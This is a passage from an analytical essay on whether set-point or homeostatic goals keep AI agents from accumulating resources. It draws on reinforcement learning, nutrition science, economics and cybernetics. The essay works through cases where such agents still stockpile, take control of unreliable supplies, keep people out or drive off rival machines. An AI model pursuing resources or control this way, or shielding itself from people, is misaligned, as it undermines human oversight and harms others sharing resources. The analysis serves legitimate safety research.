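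Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, use this freedom to make an agent more cautious. The user chooses several quantities and a region that their expected totals must fall into. A shopping agent's region might be ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of oranges and apples, for at most one euro each. The agent doesn't have to maximize any of these quantities, so where several actions would keep the region reachable, its designers can have it choose the most cautious. If the region is reachable at the start and the agent has a complete model of its surroundings, the method guarantees that the expected totals will fall inside it. The guarantee covers only averages. A shopper who tosses a coin between buying no fruit and buying twenty pieces also buys ten on average, and a robot whose battery has enough charge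 on average may still run out.

#### Diminishing returns

With diminishing returns and no cap, an agent stops only when acquiring the next unit would lose it more utility than the unit adds. An agent that is better at acquiring things loses less utility per unit, so it acquires more before stopping. For ln(1 + *x*), a small addition gains about 1/(1 + *x*) per unit, so the agent stops at 9 units if acquiring each one loses it 0.1, and at 999 if the loss is 0.001.

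An agent with several objectives that have diminishing but unbounded returns will balance them, but it has no limit on the total it wants. In one of Pihlakas's benchmarks, an agent has to collect both gold and silver. If it values *x* units of either metal at ln(1 + *x*), ten of each are worth about 4.8 and twenty of gold alone only about 3.0, so it will collect both. But a thousand of each are worth about 13.8, so it still has a reason to collect more.

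### Severe shortages

The premise that stakes stay low holds only while the agent is nearly satisfied. When the robot's charge is one point below the set point, the penalty is 1. The reward can't rise above zero, but the formula puts no limit on how far it can fall. Some variables have their own limit. A battery can't go below empty, which is 60 points below its set point and carries a penalty of 3,600. Temperature can move much further from its set point. If a fire heats the casing to 325 degrees, the penalty is 4 × 300², or 360,000.

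Suppose the designers set a penalty of 1,000 to deter the robot from taking the battery out of the emergency transmitter in the mountain hut. At 40 percent charge, taking the battery would save the robot a penalty of 400, so it leaves the battery alone, but at 20 percent it would save 1,600, so the robot takes it. A longer shortage can also lead the robot to take the battery. If it would otherwise stay at 40 percent for three time steps, taking the battery saves it 1,200 before discounting, which is enough to make it do so. Pihlakas acknowledges that a need can be bounded at any one time but unbounded over a lifetime, like a human appetite for novelty that is satisfied today and returns tomorrow.

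A set point that the agent can't reach causes similar trouble. The robot's owner might type 106 instead of 6 as the target number of parts on the shelf. With six parts on the shelf and a weight of 1, one more part would then earn the robot 100² − 99² = 199, more than it would earn by correcting a 14-point shortage of charge. Pihlakas calls such a goal a "negative utility monster" because it takes up all the agent's attention by always being the furthest from satisfied. Pihlakas recommends that the agent give up the goal, but the formula doesn't make it do so.

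Pihlakas's partial remedy for extreme behavior is to rank some constraints, such as not killing people, above all other goals, so that no shortage could outweigh them. But the agent might then accept extreme losses in everything it ranks lower. The remedy also has little to do with set points, since it prevents a particular harm only because the designers thought of that harm and forbade it.

### What the penalty for excess covers

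A regulated variable is one whose value enters the reward formula, such as the amount of food in the agent's stomach. A means is anything else that helps the agent control a regulated variable, such as food in the pantry. In Pihlakas's homeostasis benchmarks, the penalty for excess depends on readings from the agent's own body, such as how much food or water is in its stomach. The agent would therefore lose points for eating too much, but not for owning every field in the country.

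The premise that too much is as bad as too little applies to the variables an agent regulates. Instrumental convergence is about the means an agent uses to keep those variables at their set points, so the premise doesn't contradict it.

Designers can turn a means into a regulated variable, as they did with the parts on the robot's shelf. The utility function that Vamplew and colleagues suggest does this when the reward is for gathering, because gathering too much then lowers the agent's utility. However, the agent might rely on another means that the designers hadn't thought to regulate.

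Some resources are useful only up to a limit, even without a penalty for acquiring more. If the robot uses two parts a month and its owners will certainly dismantle it in a year, it has no use for more than 24 spare parts. The limit disappears if the robot has no end date and cares about the distant future as much as about today. It is hard to calculate if the robot doesn't know how many parts will break.

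Pihlakas concedes much of this in an addendum. Accumulating money and building guarantees against future risks are instrumental goals that may have no upper limit. A person can't drink a month's water in one day, but can fill a tank or earn the money to pay for it. Pihlakas answers that such goals usually bring diminishing returns and are safer when combined with homeostatic goals.

An exchange below the essay tests this answer. A commenter described an AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and which might have a helper build an impenetrable fortress around them. (The commenter's main worry was a separate problem, that a restrained agent could create an unrestrained one.) Pihlakas replied that walls are an instrumental goal too, so at some point the agent should turn to something else, or keep improving the walls "only when other objectives have been sufficiently attended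 to as well".

But a satisfied agent has already attended to its other objectives, so the reply gives no reason for it to stop working on the walls when it was supposed to rest. Unmet needs restrain an agent because time spent on walls is time taken from food or water. Once the agent has met them all, it has no better use for its time than the walls.

Building could still incur a penalty by disturbing needs the agent has already met. If the robot has a set point of 60 percent charge, a trip to the depot that leaves it at 45 percent incurs a penalty of 15², or 225. If it instead has a target range of 40 to 80 percent, the same trip incurs no penalty, so the robot has spare charge it can use to acquire things.

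Pihlakas gives a better reply to the paperclip example, arguing that whoever asked for 100 paperclips probably wants to take them away and doesn't need the bin to contain exactly 100 forever. Once the agent has delivered them, its task is over and walls are useless. This helps with tasks that end, but the robot has to keep three readings in range for as long as it runs, so it never finishes.

### When a satisfied agent does stop

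Let *L*(*a*) be the total discounted future penalty an agent expects if it takes action *a* now and does its best afterwards, and let *L*(rest) be the same total if it does nothing now. The agent stops if *L*(rest) is no larger than *L*(*a*) for every action it could take and it breaks ties in favor of rest. The tie rule matters most for agents with target ranges, because they can take many different actions while staying within those ranges.

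An agent that looks only one step ahead easily satisfies this condition. If every variable is in range and will still be in range at the next reading, doing nothing incurs no penalty, so no action can do better. A thermostat works like this. But such an agent never prepares for anything. The robot would let its battery drain to 40 percent at dusk before it looked for a way to charge.

An agent that looks further ahead is certain to stop if it expects no penalty from resting. This requires all of its variables to be in range at once and to stay there without effort for as long as it cares about the future. The agent must also be sure that no accident will disturb them and that nobody will move the set points. If it expects somebody to switch it off, it must be designed to ignore what happens to its variables afterwards. A finished task can meet these conditions, but a machine whose battery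 drains every night can't unless something else recharges it.

Even when resting carries some expected penalty, the agent may still stop. The penalty is bounded below by zero, so no action can reduce it by more than *L*(rest). If every available action would itself add more penalty than that, the agent rests. An agent that maximizes the number of paperclips has no such limit on what it might gain.

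Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a storm will leave the robot 20 points short of charge for one time step, and that a second solar panel would prevent this. Resting then has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 400 = 4. A robot with a set point stays at home, because fetching the panel has a penalty of 225, but a robot with a range goes, because its trip has no penalty. If the designers add a penalty of 5 for every trip, the robot with a range also stays at home, but it goes if the chance of a storm rises to 2 percent.

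## When set points compete

The robot at the weather station had a reason to fetch a second solar panel because a storm might drain its battery. Competition between set points can also give it a reason to fetch the panel, even when nothing is uncertain. To isolate this effect, suppose the robot knows exactly what will happen. There will be no storms or breakdowns, and nobody will move its set points or switch it off.

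### What another unit is worth

A shadow price is the amount by which an agent's total loss (here, its penalty for deviations) would fall if it had one more unit of a resource. Take an agent with two variables, *x* and *y*, which both have a set point of 10, and a budget of *B* units. Each unit raises one variable by 1, and the agent can leave units unused. Its loss is

(10 − *x*)² + (10 − *y*)²

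Because the gaps are squared, the agent minimizes its loss by splitting the budget evenly. Its loss is then 2(10 − *B*/2)². The shadow price is the rate at which this loss falls as *B* grows, which is 20 − *B* for any budget up to 20.

| Budget | Each variable | Loss | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 32 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The loss falls at a rate of 8 per unit only for very small additions to the budget. Adding a whole unit to a budget of 12 cuts the loss by 7.5, from 32 to 24.5, because each fraction of a unit helps less than the one before.

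If an agent can divide a resource freely and leave some unused, the shadow price is zero exactly when more of the resource would not reduce any deviation. For an agent that maximizes *x* + *y*, the shadow price is 1 however much of the resource it already has.

An agent that needs 20 units has no surplus after going from 12 to 20. But people may need the same eight units, and the fewer units the agent has, the more it values each additional one. If gathering each unit adds 2 to its loss, it stops at 18.

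### Resources that come in bundles

Sometimes no amount of a resource can satisfy two set points, because the resource affects both variables in a fixed ratio. Biologists study this problem with nutritional geometry, which *Protein appetite as an integrator in the obesity system* (Raubenheimer and Simpson, 2023) applies to human diets. Protein goes on one axis of a graph, and energy from fat and carbohydrate goes on the other. The amounts an animal would choose from a balanced set of foods form a point called the intake target. Each food is a straight line from the origin, often called a rail, because eating more of it adds to both axes in the same proportion. An animal can reach the target by mixing two foods whose rails lie on either side of it. If the animal has only one food and its rail misses the target, the animal has to compromise.

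Suppose the target is 15 units of protein and 85 of other energy, and the only food is 10 percent protein. If the animal eats *F* units, it gets 0.1*F* of protein and 0.9*F* of other energy. With a weight *w* on protein, its loss is

*w*(15 − 0.1*F*)² + (85 − 0.9*F*)²

and the best amount to eat is

*F* = (1.5*w* + 76.5) / (0.01*w* + 0.81)

With equal weights (*w* = 1), the animal eats about 95 units. It gets almost exactly the right amount of other energy but only 9.5 units of protein. If protein counts 100 times as much, it eats about 125 units, which leaves it 2.5 units short of protein and almost 28 units over on other energy.

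In both cases the animal stops eating while it is still short of protein. Another unit of the same food would help with protein but do equal harm by adding to the excess, so the shadow price of that food is zero. The shadow price of pure protein is about 11 with equal weights and about 500 with the heavier weighting. The agent therefore has no reason to stockpile its usual food but a strong reason to look for a different one. With equal weights, 5.6 units of pure protein would let it meet both targets, and the shadow price of protein would then fall to zero too.

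The robot whose casing warms as it charges is in the same position. Once it has charged by the best amount, about 17 points, more electricity is worth nothing to it. But its casing is then 6.7 degrees too warm, and a degree of cooling is worth about 54, so it may still look for a fan after it has stopped charging.

### Rules for combining needs

Adding up squared deviations is only one way to compare needs. An agent could instead make its largest deviation as small as possible, or satisfy one need completely before it considers the next. On the food with 10 percent protein, these rules lead to different meals:

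| Rule | Food eaten | Protein (target 15) | Other energy (target 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares, equal weights | 95 | 9.5 | 86 |
| Smallest possible worst deviation | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Sum of squares, protein weighted 100 times | 125 | 12.5 | 113 |
| Strict priority for protein | 150 | 15 | 135 |

Keramati and Gutkin's drive function, with fourth powers and equal scales, gives about 97. Taking the square root of the sum affects how rewarding a meal is but not which meal is best. Higher powers move the answer closer to the one given by the worst-deviation rule.

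The differences become much larger when the food is only 1 percent protein. An agent with strict priority for protein then eats 1,500 units, while the agent that weights protein 100 times as heavily eats about 100. Weighted needs limit one another, so the second agent accepts a protein shortage once reducing it would harm its other needs too much. Strict priority removes that limit, which matters for Pihlakas's advice to rank some constraints above all other goals. An agent can obey a ban on killing people by doing nothing, but if its top-ranked goal is to supply some quantity, it may use up any amount of other things to do so.

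The rules also divide a shared budget differently. If 12 units must cover two set points of 10 each, the sum of squares and the worst-deviation rule both give 6 units to each, while strict priority gives 10 to the higher-priority set point and 2 to the other.

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, tested whether weights have this effect on agents that learn. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to find red and blue food balls, which supplied different nutrients, and rewarded it for reducing its drive. Then they put it in an arena where every ball contained the same mixture of the two. With equal weights, the robot compromised between the nutrients. As they raised the weight on blue from 1 to 16 times the weight on red, the robot kept its blue level closer to the set point and let its red level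 vary more.

On some mixtures, the robots with equal weights ate more than the theory predicts. Yoshida and colleagues suspect that the robots had learned in training to fetch blue balls when they were short of the blue nutrient. They kept doing this when the balls contained mostly the red nutrient, which they already had too much of. So a learned agent can keep gathering something after it stops being useful.

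### Protein leverage in people and mice

Simpson and Raubenheimer (2005), in *Obesity*, proposed the protein leverage hypothesis, which holds that people behave like the agent with a heavy weight on protein. Protein typically supplies only about 15 percent of the energy people eat, so people would have to eat a lot more food to make up for a small fall in its share. The hypothesis implies that cheap fat and carbohydrate have led people to overeat by diluting the protein in modern food.

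In the key experiment, *Testing Protein Leverage in Lean Humans* (2011), Gosby, Conigrave and colleagues housed 22 lean adults for three four-day periods and let them eat as much as they liked from a menu of 28 foods. Each food came in three versions, with 10, 15 or 25 percent of its energy from protein. The researchers made the versions taste similar and hid their composition, and each person got the three diets in random order.

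| Protein share of diet | Total energy eaten (MJ) | Protein eaten (MJ) | Fat and carbohydrate eaten (MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.45 | 4.46 | 37.00 |
| 15% | 37.11 | 5.70 | 31.41 |
| 25% | 37.07 | 9.23 | 27.84 |

People ate 12 percent more energy on the 10 percent protein diet than on the 15 percent protein diet, and 70 percent of the increase came from foods they could eat at any time of day. They still got 22 percent less protein. To get as much protein as on the 15 percent diet, they would have had to eat about 53 megajoules. Their behavior was a compromise, as the weighted sum predicts.

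The 25 percent diet doesn't fit as well. If we take the 15 percent diet as the target, a protein weight of about 37 reproduces the 12 percent increase. But the same weight predicts that people on the 25 percent diet would eat 30 percent less in total, to avoid too much protein. They ate as much as before and took in 62 percent more protein. At least over four days, a shortage of protein affected how much people ate much more than an excess did. Pihlakas's premise that too much is as bad as too little may be a sensible design for a machine, but it doesn't describe how these people ate.

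Raubenheimer and Simpson combine this experiment with two others. They measure leverage with an exponent, *L*, where food intake is proportional to the protein share of the diet raised to the power *L*. If *L* is −1, people eat enough to keep their protein intake constant, and if it is 0, the protein share doesn't affect how much they eat. Across the three trials *L* is about −0.3, so a fall from 15 to 10 percent protein raises food intake by about 13 percent, not the 50 percent needed to keep protein intake constant.

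In one of the trials, 79 people in the Netherlands ate no more on a diet with 5 percent protein than on one with 15 percent. Raubenheimer and Simpson take this as a sign that leverage stops working somewhere below 10 percent. The weighted sum predicts a similar but weaker effect. With a protein weight of 37, intake peaks at about 113 units on food with 8 percent protein and falls to 109 at 5 percent, because each mouthful then contains too little protein to offset the excess.

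More recent evidence suggests protein is only part of the explanation for overeating. Hägele, Herpich and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods*, kept 21 healthy young adults in a sealed room that measured how much energy they burned. For 54 hours at a time, the participants ate freely from ultra-processed foods with either 30 or 13 percent protein. They ate 196 fewer kilocalories a day on the high-protein diet, as the hypothesis predicts. But they still took in 18 percent more energy than they used, compared with 32 percent on the other diet. They were hardly short of protein, so something else must have kept them eating. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the participants ate too fast and that the food was high in energy per gram.

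The main rival theory is that animals regulate their total energy intake and that the pleasure of eating fat overrides this control. Hu and colleagues drew that conclusion from mice on 29 diets. An agent that regulated only total energy would eat 100 units in the example above, whatever the protein share. Simpson, Senior and colleagues (2025), in *Dietary macronutrient content and energy intake in the mouse*, reanalyzed the data together with an earlier study of 25 diets. They point out that fat content and energy density were almost perfectly correlated in Hu's diets, so the results can't separate their effects. Among diets of similar energy density, mice in both studies ate more when the diet contained less protein.

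But the effect in mice was small. Simpson and colleagues estimate *L* at −0.07 and −0.08, so halving the protein share raises intake by only 5 or 6 percent. They concede that neither study measured pleasure, so the data can't rule out that pleasure matters. Simpson and Raubenheimer helped write both this reanalysis and the 2011 experiment, which makes the partly supportive result from Hägele's separate group more valuable. Protein leverage looks like a real but partial effect, and *The potential role of protein leverage in the US obesity epidemic* concludes that it is unlikely to explain the whole epidemic. A partial effect is still enough to show that an agent can take more of one thing than it needs because it is short of another.

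### Taking turns

Even when resources are plentiful, an agent with one body can't attend to all its needs at once. In the 1970s, the ethologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly described motivations as competing for a "behavioural final common path" and treated switching between activities such as feeding and drinking as a problem of minimizing a penalty over time.

If an animal is minimizing the sum of its squared deficits, an hour spent on one need reduces that sum by roughly twice the deficit times the rate at which the animal can make it up. It should therefore choose the need with the largest product of deficit and rate. Suppose it is 8 units short of food and 6 units short of water, and it can eat 2 units an hour or drink 3. The products are 16 and 18, so it should drink first, although it is shorter of food. Once the products are equal, it should alternate between eating and drinking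 in very short turns.

Switching usually takes extra effort, which makes short turns wasteful. In *A state-free optimization model for sequences of behaviour*, Grafen (2002) gives the example of an animal that has to push open a heavy door to reach its food. It opens the door once for a half-hour meal, but three times if it eats for ten minutes at a time.

Roboticists call a simple version of this situation the two-resource problem: an agent has two variables that run down and two sources in different places. Suppose each of the robot's variables rises by 1 unit an hour while the robot attends to it and falls by 1 unit an hour while it attends to the other. With turns of *b* hours, each variable swings between *b*/2 above its set point and *b*/2 below it, so the two squared deviations together average *b*²/6. If every switch adds a penalty of *s*, the average loss per hour is

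*b*²/6 + *s*/*b*

The loss per hour is smallest when *b*³ = 3*s*, where *b* is the length of a turn in hours and *s* is the switching penalty. For a penalty of 9, the best turn lasts 3 hours and the loss is 4.5 per hour. For a penalty of 72, the best turn lasts 6 hours.

More electricity or spare parts wouldn't reduce this loss, because the robot is short of time, but moving the two sources next to each other would. With a discount factor of 0.99 an hour, a loss of 4.5 an hour adds up to 450, so the robot would accept a one-off penalty of almost 450 to eliminate it. Small conflicts that never end can therefore justify large projects, even though the possible gain is limited. If the acceptable ranges were 3 units wide, three-hour turns would keep both variables in range, and only the switching penalty would remain.

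The rule for combining needs also affects which route an agent takes. *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model* describes a simulated robot that must choose between a short path to one resource and a longer path to two resources that meet different needs. An agent that gives strict priority to the need met on the short path will always take that path. An agent that adds up its deviations from its set points will take the longer path if the second need is large enough.

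Animals don't follow any of the simplest rules exactly. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea and colleagues, 2023), mice that were both hungry and thirsty chose on each trial between two spouts, one with water and one with salted liquid food, by licking one. Mice with a strict order of needs would satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, and mice that always served the greater need would soon alternate regularly. The mice did neither, and their choices weren't simply random.

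Instead, the mice chose the same spout many times in a row and then suddenly switched. When hunger and thirst were about equal, they repeated their last choice more than 90 percent of the time. Their needs affected how likely they were to switch, but the previous choice predicted the next one better than their needs did. Both spouts were equally easy to reach, so the effort of moving can't explain the long runs. The habit might have evolved where food and water are far apart, although the experiment didn't test this.

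Flies are similarly flexible. In *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding, and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility*, hungry flies covered in dust alternated between eating and cleaning themselves, and spent less time on each than flies that were only hungry or only dusty.

### Adding more set points

Extra variables sometimes restrain an agent, as advocates of homeostatic goals expect, but the agent also has to supply them. With 20 units and two set points of 10, the agent has everything it needs. If its designers add a third variable with the same set point and no other source of supply, each variable gets 6.7 units, and the shadow price rises from 0 to 6.7. A fourth raises it to 10. The agent now needs 40 units before it can stop, twice as many as it needed with two variables, even though its designers wanted it to need little.

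A new variable restrains the agent if gathering resources disturbs it. Return to the agent with two set points of 10 and only 12 units, which would gather 8 more if gathering were free. Now add a set point for temperature, and suppose each unit the agent gathers makes it one degree too warm. If it gathers *z* units, its loss is

2(4 − *z*/2)² + *z*²

which is smallest at about 2.7 units. The extra set point has cut its gathering by two thirds, and it stops while its first two needs are still unmet.

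The restraint is weaker if the designers use an acceptable temperature range instead of a single set point. An agent that can warm up by 5 degrees without a penalty gathers 6 units, and one that can warm up by 8 degrees gathers all 8 units.

The agent can also weaken the restraint by acquiring something else. After gathering 2.7 units, it would value a degree of cooling at about 5.3, and with a good enough cooler it would go back to gathering all 8 units. The temperature drive therefore gives it a reason to acquire a cooler. A drive restrains acquisition more reliably if the agent can't relieve it by acquiring anything, as with a penalty on the total amount it controls. Designers would then have to measure everything the agent controls, including things it can only access, such as a depot it has the key to.

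## Uncertainty and the value of reserves

The weather station robot can't tell how long a storm will last, so it has to decide how long a storm to prepare for, and the storm may last longer. Even when all its readings are in range, it can therefore improve its chances of keeping them there by storing more. A robot that could foresee everything would store exactly what it was going to need.

The agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips is also trying to improve its chances of success. Some doubt always remains because, as Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a machine can't rule out that it hallucinated making the paperclips or that its memories of making them are false. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to part of the book, lists as a research question how to ask for ten paperclips without also asking the AI to use the universe's resources to make success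 slightly more likely.

A set-point agent is mostly unsure about what will happen next, which is harder to settle than the paperclip agent's uncertainty about something it has already done. The robot can check its current battery charge repeatedly, but it can't measure in advance what the charge will be next February.

### How large a reserve gets

Suppose the robot's supply can fail, and the probability that the failure lasts at least *k* periods is (1/2)ᵏ. In each period without supply, the robot uses one stored unit, or takes a penalty of 100 if it has none left. Storing a unit also carries a penalty, *c*. The robot will need the *k*th unit only if the failure lasts at least *k* periods, so storing that unit reduces its expected penalty from running out by 100/2ᵏ. It should keep adding units as long as this reduction is larger than *c*.

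The sixth unit saves 1.56 and the seventh saves 0.78, so a robot that pays 1 per unit stores six.

| Cost of storing a unit | Units stored | Chance of running out | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 16 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 in 128 | 7.6 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 1 in 131,072 | 0.018 |
| 0 | No limit | Approaches zero | Approaches zero |

The robot's needs are the same in every row. It never uses more than one unit per period and never loses more than 100 per period. The storage cost, rather than these bounds, limits how much it stores, and even a tiny cost is enough. Dividing that cost by a thousand adds only ten units, because each unit is half as useful as the one before.

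However, only drawbacks that the robot itself counts will restrain it. If it empties the depot, it leaves other stations without parts, but its three ranges don't include that shortage. A robot with acceptable ranges may not count its own trips as a drawback either. That would put it close to the last row of the table, even though its designers may have chosen ranges to make it more relaxed.

The reserve also depends on how likely very long failures are. If the chance of a failure lasting at least *k* periods is 1/*k*², the average failure still lasts only about 1.6 periods, but the robot now stores 10 units at a cost of 1 (the tenth just breaks even) and 316 units at a cost of 0.001. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the chances halve with each period and only 1 percent sure that they follow 1/*k*², it still stores 31 units at a cost of 0.001, almost twice as many as if it were certain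 that they halve.

Bostrom expects the effort of acquiring resources to fall greatly. An advanced AI system could build a single spacecraft that copies itself, and the copies could gather the resources of other solar systems with no further effort from the system. His agent that cares only about a small volume of space might then never stop strengthening its defenses. In the example with halving chances, this would require each added unit to take half as much effort to store as the one before. Self-copying machines might achieve that, but a robot that has to carry each crate up a mountain can't reduce its effort this way.

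Bostrom argues that discounting does not stop an agent from expanding, because the agent discounts the future drawbacks of expansion at the same rate as the future benefits. An expansion that would be worthwhile today is therefore still worthwhile later. Discounting does matter when the agent must make a sacrifice long before it benefits. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss 20 steps away counts for only about an eighth as much as the same loss now. A robot that expects a possible failure in 20 steps, and takes a loss of 1 now for each unit it stores, would store three units instead of six. If it could wait until the failure was close, it would store all six.

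### When a shortage is worse than a surplus

In the supply example, the robot loses 100 if it is one unit short and only *c* if it has one unit too many. Designers often choose unequal penalties like these because an empty battery does more harm than an overfull one. People in Gosby and colleagues' protein experiment also responded more strongly to a shortage than to an excess.

Suppose the robot must decide today how much charge to set aside for tomorrow. Each unit it falls short has a penalty of 10, and each unit left over has a penalty of 1. Let *p* be the chance that it falls short. Setting aside one more unit saves 10 with probability *p* and adds 1 with probability 1 − *p*, so the robot should stop when

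10*p* = 1 − *p*

which gives *p* = 1/11. It therefore aims to fall short in only 1 case in 11. If it expects to need 50 units, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 10, it sets aside about 63. With a standard deviation of 20, it sets aside about 77. If a shortage is 1,000 times as bad as a surplus, it sets aside about 81 even with the smaller standard deviation.

Squared penalties that treat shortage and surplus alike have a different effect. If the robot sets aside *q* units and the average need is *μ*, its expected penalty is

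(*q* − *μ*)² + the variance of the need

The robot can't change the variance by changing *q*, so it sets aside exactly the average and keeps no safety margin, no matter how uncertain tomorrow is.

*Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1989) distinguishes risk aversion, which is how much somebody dislikes uncertainty, from "prudence", which is how much they prepare for it. A saver is prudent if the value of an extra unit rises faster and faster as their situation worsens (the third derivative of their utility function is positive). If the penalty is the square of the shortfall, an extra unit is worth 20 to an agent that is 10 units short. If the agent might instead be 5 or 15 units short, with equal chances, the unit is worth 10 or 30, which still averages 20, so the risk gives the agent no additional reason to save. With a fourth-power penalty, the unit would be worth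 4,000 to an agent that is 10 units short, but 7,000 on average to one that might be 5 or 15 units short, so the risk would lead this agent to save more.

An agent that keeps no margin still has a reason to reduce uncertainty. The same gamble between 5 and 15 units short adds 25 to the expected squared penalty, compared with a certain shortfall of 10. If the agent faces this gamble at every step and has a discount factor of 0.99, it would accept a one-off penalty of up to 2,500 to eliminate it. It might do so by taking control of whatever makes its supply unreliable. An observer who looked only at the agent's stocks would wrongly conclude that it had no interest in power.

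#### Limits on what the agent can use

The result for squared penalties also assumes that a surplus harms the agent as much as a shortage does, and that the agent can spread a shortage over time. Neither assumption holds for most stored resources.

Suppose the robot's battery will drain by either 10 or 30 points tomorrow, with equal chances. If the robot can prepare only by overcharging the battery today, and the penalty depends on tomorrow evening's reading, it should add 20 points, which will leave the battery 10 points too high or 10 too low. If the robot also has a spare battery to draw on as needed, charge left in the spare does no harm. So if storing charge has no penalty either, the robot stores 30 points there, enough for the worse case.

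The other limit is that an agent can't consume what it doesn't have. For example, a robot might aim to use 10 units of fuel every day, with squared penalties. It has 10 units now and will get 7 the day after tomorrow. Tomorrow it will get either nothing or 8 units, with equal chances, so 4 on average. If it can borrow against later deliveries, or if tomorrow's delivery is certain to be 4 units, it uses 7 units today. If the delivery is uncertain and it can't borrow, it uses only about 6.4 today. This is because it couldn't shift part of the shortage to the third day if the delivery failed, and squaring makes one large shortage worse than two smaller ones with the same total.

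### Why people stop saving

Economists have studied a similar problem in households that save because their income is uncertain. Carroll (2001), in *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints*, describes people who are impatient to spend their savings now but also prudent, so they fear a bad year more as their savings shrink. The two motives balance at a target reserve. People save more when they have less than this target and spend the excess when they have more.

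Carroll simulated households whose income varied from year to year, with a 0.5 percent chance each year that it would fall to zero. When households expected their income to grow by 3 percent a year, they held reserves averaging 0.43 of a year's income, or about five months' worth. When they expected no growth, they held about five times as much, 2.26 years' worth, because they had less reason to spend early if their income wasn't going to rise.

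Being able to borrow also greatly reduced savings. In another version, unemployment could halve a household's income but never eliminate it. Households that couldn't borrow held 0.28 of a year's income on average, while those that could borrow up to 0.3 of a year's income were slightly in debt. The credit replaced an almost exactly equal amount of savings. Similarly, a dependable promise to deliver two spare parts within a day could replace two parts in the robot's crate, but only if the robot believes the promise. The robot would then have a reason to care whether the people who made the promise can keep it.

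A finite target isn't guaranteed. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) proves that a sufficiently strong form of impatience gives each saver a target. Under a weaker form, the population's ratio of savings to income can still settle, while an individual's ratio may have no upper bound.

Impatience probably cannot restrain a set-point agent at all once its needs are met. Households stop saving because they would enjoy spending the money. Carroll mentions a model with squared penalties in which people have a "bliss point" beyond which more consumption makes them worse off, and considers this unattractive as a description of people. But for a set-point agent, the bliss point is the set point. Once its variables are there, the agent gains nothing by using up a surplus today, so keeping it involves no sacrifice. Its reserve is limited instead by the effort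 and resources needed to gather and store things, and possibly by an end date after which it needs nothing.

Carroll's model is also a better account of what a careful planner should do than of what people do. Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri (2007) tested it on Italian households that had reported, in surveys in 2002 and 2004, how much wealth they held as a precaution. The results did not support the model.

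### Knowledge and variety as substitutes for storage

An agent can also prepare by finding out what is going to happen. In the supply example, when each stored unit adds 1 to the robot's loss, its expected loss is about 7.6. If it knew in advance how long the failure would last, it would store exactly that many units, one on average, and its expected loss would be 1. A perfect forecast would therefore reduce its expected loss by about 6.6. When each stored unit adds only 0.001, the same forecast would reduce it by less than 0.02. Bostrom expects many agents to want information as a means to their goals, but an agent that loses little by storing things has less need of it.

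Herbert Simon, whose house seller accepted the first good offer, applied similar ideas to a simple animal in *Rational choice and the structure of the environment* (1956). The animal wanders through a branching network of paths in which a few of the branch points have food. It can see a few moves ahead, and its body can store enough energy for a limited number of moves. If it finds food quickly enough on average, it can rest for the remainder of its time. Let *f* be the fraction of points with food, *d* the number of branches at each point, *v* the number of moves it can see ahead and *H* the number of moves it can make between meals. The chance that it starves before its next meal is

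(1 − *f*)^(*d*ᵛ(*H* − *v*))

For example, suppose one point in 10,000 has food, each point has ten branches, and the animal can see three moves ahead and store energy for 100 moves. Its chance of starving is about 6 in 100,000. Storing energy for another ten moves lowers the chance to about 2 in 100,000. Seeing one move further lowers it far more, because the animal checks ten times as many new points with every move. To get the same benefit from storage alone, it would need enough energy for about 960 moves.

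Simon also considered animals with several needs, each with its own limited store. If the animal also needs water, which is as rare as food, and can look for both at once, its chance of running out of something roughly doubles. Storing enough of each for about seven more moves undoes the increase. Several needs therefore call for somewhat larger stores, though far from unlimited ones, and the animal doesn't need to compare its needs on a common scale. Simon's animal can't store anything outside its body, so the model doesn't show what it would do if it could.

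A decade later, *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) described two mechanisms that help an organism with many needs cope with unpredictable threats. One makes the organism stop pursuing a goal so that no single goal takes up all its attention. The other interrupts the organism's current activity when something urgent happens, much as fear does. An agent that can drop its work and react in time needs a smaller reserve than one that always finishes what it started.

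Storing more of the same thing also doesn't help with every problem. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety, under which a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. In the simplest case, each response produces a different outcome for each disturbance. A regulator that faces eight disturbances with only two responses can then reduce the outcomes to four at best. It needs eight responses to get the same outcome every time.

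A thousand spare batteries won't help the robot when leaves block its air vent. It may also need a brush, a ladder and a heater, so an agent that prepares for many kinds of trouble may acquire a wide range of things without having much of any one. Acceptable ranges reduce the variety it needs, because several outcomes can count as satisfactory. A designer can reduce it further by shielding the agent from disturbances. With a mesh over the vent to keep out leaves, for example, the robot no longer needs the brush. But an agent can also shield itself, and it may try to keep people out as well.

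### Threats and rivals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that agents whose desires are chosen at random lean toward choices that leave less to chance. How strongly a set-point agent does this depends on whether it minimizes its average deviation or maximizes its chance of never leaving its ranges. The two goals sound similar, and a designer might easily write one while meaning the other.

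Suppose another machine uses the same depot as the robot. Each month there is a 1 percent chance that the other machine takes something the robot needs and leaves the robot's battery 20 points below its range for that month. The robot expects to run for ten years, or 120 months, and doesn't discount the future. The robot could try to drive the other machine away for good, but if it fails, its battery will be 20 points below its range for the whole ten years.

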